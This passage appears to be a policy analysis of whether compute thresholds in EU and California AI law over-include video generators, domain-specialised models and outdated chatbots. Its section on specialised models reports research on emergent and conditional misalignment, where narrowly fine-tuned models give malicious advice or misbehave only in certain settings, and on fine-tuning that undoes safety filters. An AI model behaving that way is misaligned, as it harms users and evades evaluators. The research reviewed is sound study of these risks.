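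Movie Gen's own total may be lower than Epoch's figure. According to Meta's paper, *Movie Gen* (2024), the model has 30 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on up to 6,144 H100 chips. A clip of about ten seconds at 768 by 768 pixels becomes roughly 73,000 tokens. The usual formula, six operations per parameter per token, underestimates the cost of such long sequences. It leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares every token with every other token in the clip. A rough correction is:

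C ≈ (6 × P + 12 × n × d × L) × D

P is the number of parameters and D the total number of training tokens, as before. The new terms are n, the number of tokens in a clip, d, the width of the network (6,144), and L, its number of layers (48). For the longest clips, attention takes about 2.6 × 10^11 operations per token and everything else about 1.8 × 10^11. Applying the formula to Meta's training stages gives these estimates:

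| Stage | Samples | Tokens per sample | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 256 | 9 × 10^22 |
| Video, 256 pixels | 395 million | up to 8,192 | 7 × 10^23 |
| Video, 768 pixels | 74 million | up to 73,728 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

The total is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. It leaves out fine-tuning but treats every clip as full length. Epoch may have used a different method, such as counting chip-hours. If the lower total is right, Sora and Veo would have needed more than three times Movie Gen's compute to cross the threshold. Their better-looking output is weak evidence that they used that much.

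Output can also improve without much extra compute. Meta improved Movie Gen's motion and appearance by fine-tuning it on a small set of hand-picked videos, using 512 chips. Although other comparisons favoured Sora, The Decoder's *Meta unveils Movie Gen AI model for video image and audio generation* reported that Meta's own evaluation put Movie Gen slightly ahead of the Sora examples OpenAI had shown by then. Epoch's user tests and leaderboards are better evidence than a developer's evaluation of its own model, but they still measure what viewers like.

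Even so, a video model could easily pass 10^25 FLOP. Movie Gen produces 768-pixel video, which a smaller, separate model enlarges to full HD. If Meta had trained the main model on the same number of full-HD clips, that stage of training alone would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The extra compute would have made the video sharper, which might help a forger but not someone building a weapon.

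Still images need far less compute than video. Stable Diffusion 3, Epoch's reference point for image generators, reportedly took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, which is under a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In Movie Gen's design, a 768-pixel image takes about one seventy-fifth as much compute as a ten-second clip at the same resolution. A model the size of Movie Gen would have to process about 23 billion such images to reach 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's image collection contained only about a billion.

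Newer video models may have used much more compute. The investment firm Activant Capital names Runway's Gen-4.5 and xAI's Grok Imagine among current generators, and OpenAI has released Sora 2. None of the three is on Epoch's list, which stops in mid-2025. Most video models are probably still well below the American threshold of 10^26, since it is about thirty times the estimate for Movie Gen.

### The case that video generators are over-included

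The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A video generator seems poorly suited to causing the first three. It produces a few seconds of footage rather than a laboratory protocol or a working program, and it doesn't carry out plans of its own, as a model would have to do to evade human control.

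A clip could in principle display written instructions. Movie Gen has a component for drawing text, but it handles words that the user requests in the prompt, so the user would already need to know the instructions.

Video models also seem to have little specialist knowledge. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 on medical images. The model had trouble finding the right structure when a prompt used medical terms, and it distorted organs even when it only had to zoom in. In tasks involving computer interfaces, it imitated clicks without capturing their purpose. Sora 2 scored 2.1 out of 4 on the medical tasks, against 0.3 for Veo 3. A model that can't find a named organ is unlikely to be able to guide someone through making a pathogen, though these tests didn't measure weapons knowledge.

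Commercial video products are harder to assess because a language model often rewrites the user's prompt before the video model receives it. Meta used a version of Llama 3 for this, and Google's online service for Veo also has a rewriter. If the rewriter added a correct recipe for a toxin and the video illustrated it, the dangerous knowledge would have come from the language model, which regulators should assess separately.

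### Manipulation and realistic fakes

The fourth risk in the Code, harmful manipulation, is the best reason to include video generators. Developers train these models to produce convincing footage of people, which is what a political forger wants. At least 60% of the clips in Movie Gen's high-resolution training set contained humans. Meta searched for these clips using a list of 600 human actions and expressions, and its raters judged how closely the model's output resembled real video. With a good generator, one person could produce many versions of an event that never happened and tailor each to a different audience.

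That could be a systemic risk in the EU, but usually not a catastrophic risk in California, whose list of causes doesn't include deception. A fake video might set off a deadly riot, but the model's contribution would be hard to separate from the effects of existing tensions and the platforms that spread the video. A law could therefore cover Veo for a reason lawmakers intended, even though Veo poses little catastrophic risk.

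It is less clear that 10^25 FLOP is the right threshold for manipulation. Epoch believes most leading video generators other than Sora and Veo used less training compute. Some capable ones, such as HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1, are openly available, so a user can run them without the developer's filters. A forger needs only a clip that fools people watching on a phone. If smaller models can already produce one, extra duties on the largest generators will remove only part of the risk, because forgers can switch to a smaller one.

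### Do video models reason?

Another argument for inclusion is that video models may be turning into general problem-solvers. The main evidence comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether Veo could do tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for ("zero-shot" tasks). They gave the model a starting image and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. In a maze task, for example, the image showed a red circle at the start, and the video had to show it moving to a green circle without crossing a wall.

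The study analysed 18,384 videos. The researchers made twelve videos for each of 62 tasks and judged themselves how many had succeeded. They measured seven other tasks more systematically, comparing Veo 3 with Veo 2, released about six months earlier. Most of the results below are for the best of ten attempts, but the analogy result is for a single attempt.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
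| Finding edges in photographs | 0.77 out of 1 | 0.90 for the best specialised model |
| Separating objects in a picture | 0.74 out of 1 | 0.73 for Google's image editor Nano Banana |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | up to 93% | around chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Analogies using reflection or rotation | below the 33% expected by chance | also below chance for Veo 2 |

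The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When Veo had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points on recognisable shapes and 64 on random ones. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore regard their scores as a lower bound on what Veo can do. However, counting the best of ten attempts overstates how reliable the model would be for someone who needs the right answer first time.

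The prompt rewriter could also have helped. The researchers think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles before the video model drew the answers. To check whether the same was true of mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they gave the starting images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images. It couldn't solve those tasks reliably by itself, so the video model probably contributed much of the solution.

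A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion, that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners without help, particularly over long sequences of steps. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including geometry, physics and following a path. They ran each prompt six times on six models from the Veo, Sora, Kling and Seedance families, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the videos from 0 to 4. Average scores ranged from 0.64 for Kling to 1.72 for Sora 2, with Veo 3 at about 1.45. No model averaged more than 0.6 for following instructions.

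The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The Google DeepMind study mainly measured whether Veo could solve a task at least once, while MME-CoF averaged scores over all attempts. MME-CoF is also small, uses an automatic grader and includes steady camera work in its score. Kling scored highest for visual stability and almost zero for following instructions, so a model's overall score can depend more on how its video looks than on whether it reasoned correctly.

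In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small video models from scratch to show a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's cube after each of nine prescribed turns. The camera showed only three faces, so the model had to keep track of colours it couldn't see. The largest model, with a billion parameters, got all the visible colours right in 83.7% of the frames that followed a turn, after about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP of training. A model with 2.8 million parameters that worked with lists of colours instead of video was right 99.9% of the time after twenty turns, using roughly one eight-thousandth as much training compute.

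Most of the video model's compute evidently went into learning to produce the pictures rather than working out where the colours were. This experiment used one artificial puzzle and models far smaller than Veo, so the same ratio won't apply to commercial generators. But it suggests that training on video with 10^25 FLOP produces much less reasoning ability than training on text with the same amount of compute.

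None of the tasks in these three studies is dangerous by itself. The Google DeepMind results matter more for the legal definition, because a model that edits images, separates objects and solves mazes can reasonably be said to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Google would struggle to argue that Veo is too narrow to be general-purpose, because its own researchers predict that such models will become general-purpose systems for vision. It could still argue that Veo lacks high-impact capabilities.

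### Which models are "the most advanced"?

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission says that this standard will rise as the technology improves, but its guidelines don't specify whether to compare video generators with language models. The table shows how this choice would affect two generators trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

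| Comparison | One of the best video generators | A generator well behind the best |
|---|---|---|
| With all general-purpose models, on overall ability | can leave the class | can leave the class |
| With other video generators only | stays in | can leave the class |
| With leading language models, on any single ability | stays in | stays in if those models can't make video |

On the first reading, Google could submit results from tests of coding, chemistry and long-term planning, in which Veo would presumably do far worse than the leading language models. On the second, those results would be irrelevant, and Veo's place at the top of the video leaderboards would count against Google. The third reading is implausibly broad, since even a mediocre video generator could qualify as one of the most advanced models simply because a chatbot can't make videos.

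The Act's wording favours comparing a model with all general-purpose models. It refers to the most advanced models without dividing them by type of output, and the Commission describes systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". If models were compared only with others of the same type, some video generator would always count as having high-impact capabilities, even if every video generator were harmless. A regulator would also have to decide how narrowly to define each type, since a model could be the most advanced generator of cartoons but unremarkable at everything else.

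Practical arguments support the narrower comparison. Video and language models have few benchmarks in common, so ranking them together requires deciding how much weight to give making a film relative to writing a program. The Commission also deliberately included text-to-video models in its test for general-purpose status. If providers could always exempt a video generator from the extra duties by pointing to a better chatbot, the 10^25 presumption would have almost no lasting effect on stand-alone video models.

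That result may be acceptable, because the Commission has another way to cover a dangerous video generator. Even after agreeing that the compute presumption shouldn't apply, it can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. A generator that caused serious deception across the EU could be a candidate. The comparison with all models would exclude video generators that are merely large, while officials could still act on evidence about a particular one. One difficulty is that, under the guidelines, the Commission will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and a video model's total could be high just because its developer trained it on sharper or longer clips.

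### Video inside general models

The dispute may involve fewer models over time, because developers are increasingly building image and video output into general language models. Nano Banana, the image editor in the Google DeepMind comparison, belongs to the Gemini family. Most leading video generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. According to Activant Capital, xAI's Grok Imagine instead predicts pieces of a picture in sequence, much as a language model predicts words. That similarity could make it easier to combine image and video generators with language models.

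If one model writes code, answers chemistry questions and makes videos, its language abilities are enough reason to examine it, so nobody needs to decide whether video generation alone would justify the duties. That decision is still necessary when a chatbot sends requests to a separate video generator, because the generator is its own model.

### What would settle the dispute

The Commission could answer the legal question by stating in its guidelines which models it will use for comparison. A published decision on a video generator would be more useful, because it would show how officials weigh missing abilities, such as coding, against exceptional ones, such as producing realistic footage.

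The compute estimates would improve greatly if OpenAI and Google published the size of their video models, the number and length of the training clips, and the resolution used at each stage of training. Meta published all of this for Movie Gen, so outsiders can estimate its total training compute to within a factor of a few.

Two experiments would test the risks directly. In one, testers would try to get laboratory procedures or attack plans out of a video generator with the prompt rewriter switched off, then compare the results with a language model's output. If the videos added nothing useful, the weapons and cyber risks would be a poor reason for including stand-alone generators. In the other, viewers would judge real clips alongside fakes from generators trained with about 10^24 FLOP and from others trained with more than 10^25. If the larger models' fakes fooled no more people, crossing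 the threshold would be a bad indicator of manipulation risk too. If they fooled many more, that would be a strong reason to keep the larger models in the EU's class, but not to call them catastrophic in California's sense.

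## Whether domain-specialised models have narrow risks

A legal or medical assistant is harder to classify than a video generator, because it is usually a general language model with extra training. If its training compute exceeds the threshold, the provider may argue that a product for lawyers can cause harm only in legal work. Whether that is true depends on how the provider specialised the model. A model that learned virology and was later trained to draft contracts can probably still help someone build a biological weapon, while a model that never learned virology may be unable to.

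### Three ways to specialise a model

If a developer trains a model from scratch on data from a single field, as the makers of protein models do, the model learns few abilities outside that field.

More often, a company fine-tunes a general model on examples from one trade. This changes the model's behaviour much more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around existing capabilities, and that a little further fine-tuning can bring a hidden capability back. A general model fine-tuned for contract law has therefore probably kept its knowledge of chemistry, even if it no longer answers chemistry questions directly.

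The cheapest way to specialise a general model leaves its parameters unchanged. A company instructs the model to discuss only tax, for example, or adds a filter that blocks other subjects. The model remains as capable as before, and the European Commission doesn't accept such safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class.

| Method | Abilities outside the field | How someone could obtain them |
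|---|---|---|
| Training only on one field's data | mostly never learned | teach the model from scratch |
| Fine-tuning a general model | mostly kept | fine-tune it a little more |
| Instructions or filters | fully kept | remove or get around the restriction |

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on one task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call "emergent misalignment". Its answers included advice that users electrocute themselves and arguments for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

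The effect depended on both the flaws in the code and their apparent purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect did not arise when the training answers contained secure code, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) noted this difference in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and tried to replicate the finding more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code, then had them complete 240 unfinished sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 described ending the friendship after training on secure code, but confronting the person with a gun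 after training on insecure code.

GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs. The misbehaviour appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

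Training on other kinds of bad data has similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after training on harmful medical or sports advice, and 35% after training on harmful financial advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including law and health (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user needed money quickly, the version trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

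Versions trained on correct advice in the same fields stayed aligned, so a provider that fine-tunes a legal model on sound legal work has little reason to expect this kind of misbehaviour. The problem also seems fairly easy to fix if it occurs. In one OpenAI experiment, training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

The effect also varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relationship to size, which conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that larger models are more susceptible. The model with the highest average had also become less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Misbehaviour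 related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons increased least overall, by no more than 0.176 for any model, which is mildly reassuring about catastrophic risk.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to villainous characters, or "personas". Strengthening one of these patterns made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open models. Training on the human-written stories behind those patterns did not reliably cause misalignment, although training on artificial questions and answers based on the same stories did.

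Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half.

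This dispute affects how a regulator should test specialised models. If Li and colleagues are right, a legal model is most likely to behave at its worst on questions that resemble its legal training, so a general set of questions could miss that behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this problem. A DeepSeek model trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful data looked aligned on the standard questions but misbehaved when its instructions set up a coding task.

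These studies all concern a model's inclinations rather than its capabilities. Training a model on bad car advice doesn't teach it to design a pathogen, so emergent misalignment can't by itself make a harmless model catastrophic. But it does mean a provider can't cite narrow fine-tuning data as proof that the model's behaviour is unchanged elsewhere.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The best evidence that developers can limit what a language model can do comes from removing dangerous material before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They used another language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that someone could misuse. Their strictest filter removed any training document containing at least two of those terms, or 8.42% of documents in the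 main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

The researchers measured the models' remaining knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biological threats. The test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

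The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this well, whereas earlier safeguards added after training usually failed within several hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A law firm could presumably disable such a safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

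But their attack was small. By the usual formula, it took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.06% of the compute used to train the model. Fine-tuning often uses about 1%, roughly 18 times as much, and they didn't test an attack of that size. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could afford more compute, but think good training data would be harder to get. The dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make.

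Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given: when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Other researchers have found that filtering works poorly against tendencies such as producing toxic text, perhaps because these don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents.

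The models took only about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data. The result is therefore promising for general models with one dangerous subject removed, but it doesn't yet justify exempting a model above the threshold.

### Code models and cyberattacks

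Programming is a harder case than law because programming skill is itself useful for causing a catastrophe. A programmer who finds a security flaw in order to fix it has already done much of an attacker's work.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is the clearest example of a model gaining specialised abilities from general improvements. Anthropic says that it didn't explicitly train the model's cyber abilities and that they followed from improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A legal commentary published by Mondaq similarly notes that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find its vulnerabilities. It also mentions claims that people without formal security training used Mythos to build working attacks. Anthropic limited access to selected partners, citing the risk of misuse.

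A company has an interest in presenting its model as powerful, so the outside evaluations matter. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers gave it network access and told it to attack. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits, which turn a known weakness into a usable attack.

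Mythos is a general-purpose model, so its success doesn't prove that a model trained only on code would be equally dangerous. Some of that success may come from planning or from knowledge that a pure code model would lack. But it undermines the argument that a coding assistant is low-risk because its provider sells it only to programmers. If such a model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, its speciality is a reason to test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and setting a threshold that requires this testing is probably not a mistake.

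Filtering the training data is also less promising here than in biology. A developer could remove articles about hacking, but much of the skill needed to find a flaw comes from understanding how ordinary programs work, and removing that understanding would ruin the product.

### Biology models below the threshold

Biological sequence models do one kind of task and use relatively little compute, but that task may be hazardous. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, generates proteins and took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, analyses and generates DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens).

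| Model or rule | FLOP | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110's threshold for biology models (revoked) | 10^23 | 1% |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 100% |

Both models would have exceeded the American order's special threshold by a wide margin. A successor with five times Evo 2's compute would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it would probably still fall outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model because it generates DNA rather than language.

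A model that can propose useful proteins or genomes might also help design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Because of this risk, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. A user would still need laboratory skills and equipment to make anything the model designed. Hooker doubted that the largest biology models of 2024 posed a clearly different risk from earlier ones. It remains uncertain how hazardous the current models are.

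Protein models are poor examples of over-inclusion because the general thresholds don't catch them. If they turn out to be dangerous, the laws will have missed them. They also show why a narrow task is weak evidence of low risk. A protein model can't write a phishing email or attack a computer network, but those limits would do little to reassure a regulator worried about biological weapons.

### When fine-tuning makes a firm a provider

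Most domain-specialised models come from companies that adapt someone else's general model. If adapting a systemic-risk model always made a company a provider with the full set of duties, the rules could catch thousands of law firms and hospitals. The European Commission avoids this by treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

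Suppose a legal software firm starts with a model trained on 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The firm would become the provider of the modified model above:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A firm adapting a 405-billion-parameter model would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to reach the compute limit for becoming the model's provider. One pass through 10 billion tokens of contracts and judgments would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a five-hundredth of that limit, so the firm could repeat this training many times without becoming the provider.

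The limit is lower if the firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission then uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm that spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on its version for legal work would exceed this lower limit but not the one based on the true total. Since many leading developers keep their training compute secret, a firm could become a provider partly because its supplier didn't disclose the figure.

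A firm that crosses the limit has to notify the European Commission, and its model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities because the original model did. The firm also takes on the extra safety duties, but its general documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications crossed the limit, which was designed mainly for the future.

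If the original developer makes the legal version itself, however, the Commission regards that work as part of the same model's life. The legal version therefore doesn't count as a separate model with its own duties, and the provider can't easily argue that it deserves different treatment because it is narrower.

The one-third rule therefore avoids much of the over-inclusion of companies that adapt models, but very little compute can change a model's behaviour greatly. If each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples were 500 tokens long, training the 405-billion-parameter model on them would take about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 1.3 × 10^25 limit. The Commission's compute test wouldn't flag such a modification, though its underlying criterion of a significant change in risk could still cover it.

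### Testing a claim of narrow risk

The claim of low risk is most convincing for a model trained from scratch on a field with no obvious route to a catastrophe. Such models will probably be rare above the EU threshold, at least among text models, because fields like law and accountancy seem unlikely to supply the trillions of tokens needed. Developers who want a very capable legal model will usually start from a general one, so most specialised language models above the threshold will also have general abilities.

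For those models, a provider should have to show that the dangerous abilities stay missing even when someone tries hard to restore them. Testers would need the model itself, without its filters or special instructions. They would fine-tune it on safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks, then give it relevant documents and search tools, since O'Brien and colleagues found that this combination defeated all their defences. They would run the same tests on a freely available general model trained with much less compute. If the specialised model did no better, it would add little to what an attacker could already get.

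The fine-tuning would cost little compared with the original training. Good test data might cost more, though developers could share it. Testers would also have to check the model's behaviour on ordinary questions and in its professional setting, because *Conditional misalignment* shows that ordinary questions alone may not be enough.

Passing the test would be far better evidence of safety than a list of customers or a description of the fine-tuning data, though it wouldn't be proof, because a stronger attack might still succeed. A contract-drafting model made from a leading chatbot would probably fail, in which case the threshold would have correctly included it. A general model trained without any dangerous biology might pass the biological part, but it would still need a separate test for cyberattacks, especially if it could write good code.

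## Training compute that adds little capability

A general chatbot can take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and still be far weaker than the best models. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download. Training it took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the EU threshold. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines a language model's benchmark results into one score. At least 20 of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists as above 10^25 FLOP score lower on this index than Kimi K2.5.

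Many of these models were among the best when they came out, but newer ones have since overtaken them. Some developers also got less capability from their compute than competitors did. A model near the threshold may also cross it because the EU's counting rules can include compute that improved the model only slightly.

### What the EU counts

The European Commission tells providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines give these examples:

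| Use of compute | Counted? | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | yes | the main training run and later fine-tuning |
| Non-public synthetic data | yes | generating training data with a model, including samples the developer discards |
| Merged or inherited weights | yes | the earlier training of parameters taken from other models |
| Public synthetic data | no | generating data that anyone can access |
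| Evaluations and red-teaming | no | measuring the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | no | work that helps only through what the researchers learn |
| Parent models used in distillation | no | training the stronger model that a smaller one learns from |
| Reward models and similar helpers | no | training a model that scores answers during fine-tuning |
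| Recomputed activations | no | repeating intermediate calculations to save memory |

This wide count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For the 10^23 figure that helps identify general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates parameters.

Excluding experiments from the compute count prevents a lot of possible over-inclusion. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If the Commission counted experiments, a company that tried many ideas before its final run could cross the threshold, while a competitor that needed fewer experiments to produce the same model could stay below it.

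The rule on merged weights is stricter. A developer that averages two separately trained models, each with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, has to report 1.2 × 10^25, even if the merged model is barely better than either one. Developers more often merge several versions of one base model. The guidelines don't specify whether to count the base model's compute only once, though counting it more than once would make little sense.

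All operations count equally toward the FLOP total, whatever their numerical precision. Chips can typically do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but it represents each number more coarsely. Switching to 8-bit saves chip time but leaves the total unchanged, even if the coarser arithmetic makes the model slightly worse.

### A model that crosses because of synthetic data

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

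6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

One trillion of those tokens came from the company's own generator, a language model with 400 billion parameters. The generator wrote ten trillion tokens, and the company threw away nine tenths of them and kept the results private. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, against six in training:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

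The total is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is above the threshold. Small changes to the example put it back below:

| Case | Added by synthetic data | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten trillion tokens count, as the EU requires | 8 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | yes |
| Only the trillion kept tokens count | 8 × 10^23 | 7.1 × 10^24 | no |
| The company publishes all the data | 0 | 6.3 × 10^24 | no |
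| A more reliable generator writes two trillion tokens to get one trillion good ones | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 | no |

The Commission counts discarded samples because a developer can't select the best ten out of a hundred without generating all hundred. That makes sense when careful selection produces better data. But total compute also rises when the generator is unreliable, and the finished model could be equally good in the first and last rows of the table.

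The company could bring the model below the threshold by publishing the data, but this would help its competitors. The guidelines don't specify whether publishing only the trillion tokens that the company kept would be enough. If the other nine trillion still counted, the total would be about 1.35 × 10^25 and the model would remain above the threshold. If the company had rejected all ten trillion tokens as a failed experiment, none of the compute used on them would count.

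The type of generator affects the compute count even more than the number of discarded tokens does. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Hooker complained that earlier policies didn't make clear how to count such mixture-of-experts models. The Commission counts the operations performed, so generating ten trillion tokens with a model like Maverick would add only about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

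The permitted 30% error also leaves some doubt about the original result. If the company overestimated its total by that much, the true figure would be almost exactly 10^25.

Nobody outside the AI companies can tell how often generating synthetic data puts a model over a compute threshold. When Epoch AI has enough information, it usually estimates compute from a model's number of parameters and training tokens, which would miss most of the compute used to generate data.

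### Small models with very long training

Developers often overtrain small models, meaning they use far more data than would give the best result for the training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting the compute per answer tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. An overtrained model can therefore have a high training FLOP total for its ability.

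Even so, overtraining rarely takes a small model past the EU threshold. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the necessary amount of data would be:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.08 × 10^14 tokens

That is 208 trillion tokens, almost six times the 36 trillion used in the longest training runs among the European Commission's worked examples. One of those runs trained a model with 600 million parameters and used only 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

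Repeating data makes little difference here. In another of the Commission's examples, the developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters by making 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens. A model usually learns less from later passes than from the first few, but every pass counts in full toward training compute. The developer would still have needed about 10,500 passes to reach 10^25 FLOP.

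Medium-sized models can reach the threshold if they are trained on enough data. A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens needs only about 46 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would have reached the threshold with about 27% more training. If that extra training had improved its ability only a little, the model would have changed legal status without becoming much more dangerous.

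Estimates based on chip time can also be too high. The Commission's examples include a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which it converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. At that figure, the model would have trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as in any of its other examples. The chips probably ran well below 50% utilisation or spent part of the time on something else, such as running a larger parent model. A provider that makes the same assumption near 10^25 FLOP could notify the Commission about a model that is below the threshold.

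### Models that newer ones have overtaken

Several entries on Epoch AI's list are only just above 10^25 FLOP. Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2. Epoch puts Mistral Large, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and the Saudi oil company Aramco's Metabrain at 1.1 × 10^25 each. It estimated the Mistral figure from the cost of training and the price of renting chips, and the other two from the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

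Inflection-2.5 may not belong on the list. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch raised this to 1.0 × 10^25 because it assumed that Inflection-2.5, which outperformed Inflection-2, must have used at least as much compute. But better data and methods can produce a stronger model with less compute.

ECI scores show how far Mistral Large and some bigger models have fallen behind:

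| Model | Release | Training FLOP | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 120.9 |
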